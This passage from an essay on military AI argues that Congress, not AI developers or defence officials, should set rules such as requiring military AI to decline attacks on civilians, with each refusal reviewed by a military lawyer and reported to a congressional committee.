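The comparison with a soldier is imperfect because a court martial can decide whether an order the soldier refused was lawful, whereas an AI system's developer has in effect already decided, perhaps years earlier and without knowing anything about the war. A company can reduce this problem by stating its limits before it signs a contract, which gives the government a chance to buy elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But if every good supplier had the same limits, the government would have no real choice, and private companies would in practice be setting military policy.

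Congress could solve that problem by writing the rule itself. Albergotti noted that Lawfare made a similar argument during the dispute, objecting that a defence secretary and a chief executive were bargaining over terms that Congress should set. A law could require military AI to decline attacks directed at civilians, and require a military lawyer to review every refusal and report it to a congressional committee. Elected representatives would then have chosen the safeguard, and no company would have to take calls during an attack.

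A law of this kind would still depend on public opinion. Congress could repeal it during a war, when the voters who favoured a strike would be angriest. But members of Congress would have to vote in public to let the armed forces' machines help kill civilians, and they would debate the law and ethics in front of the whole country before anyone could give the order.
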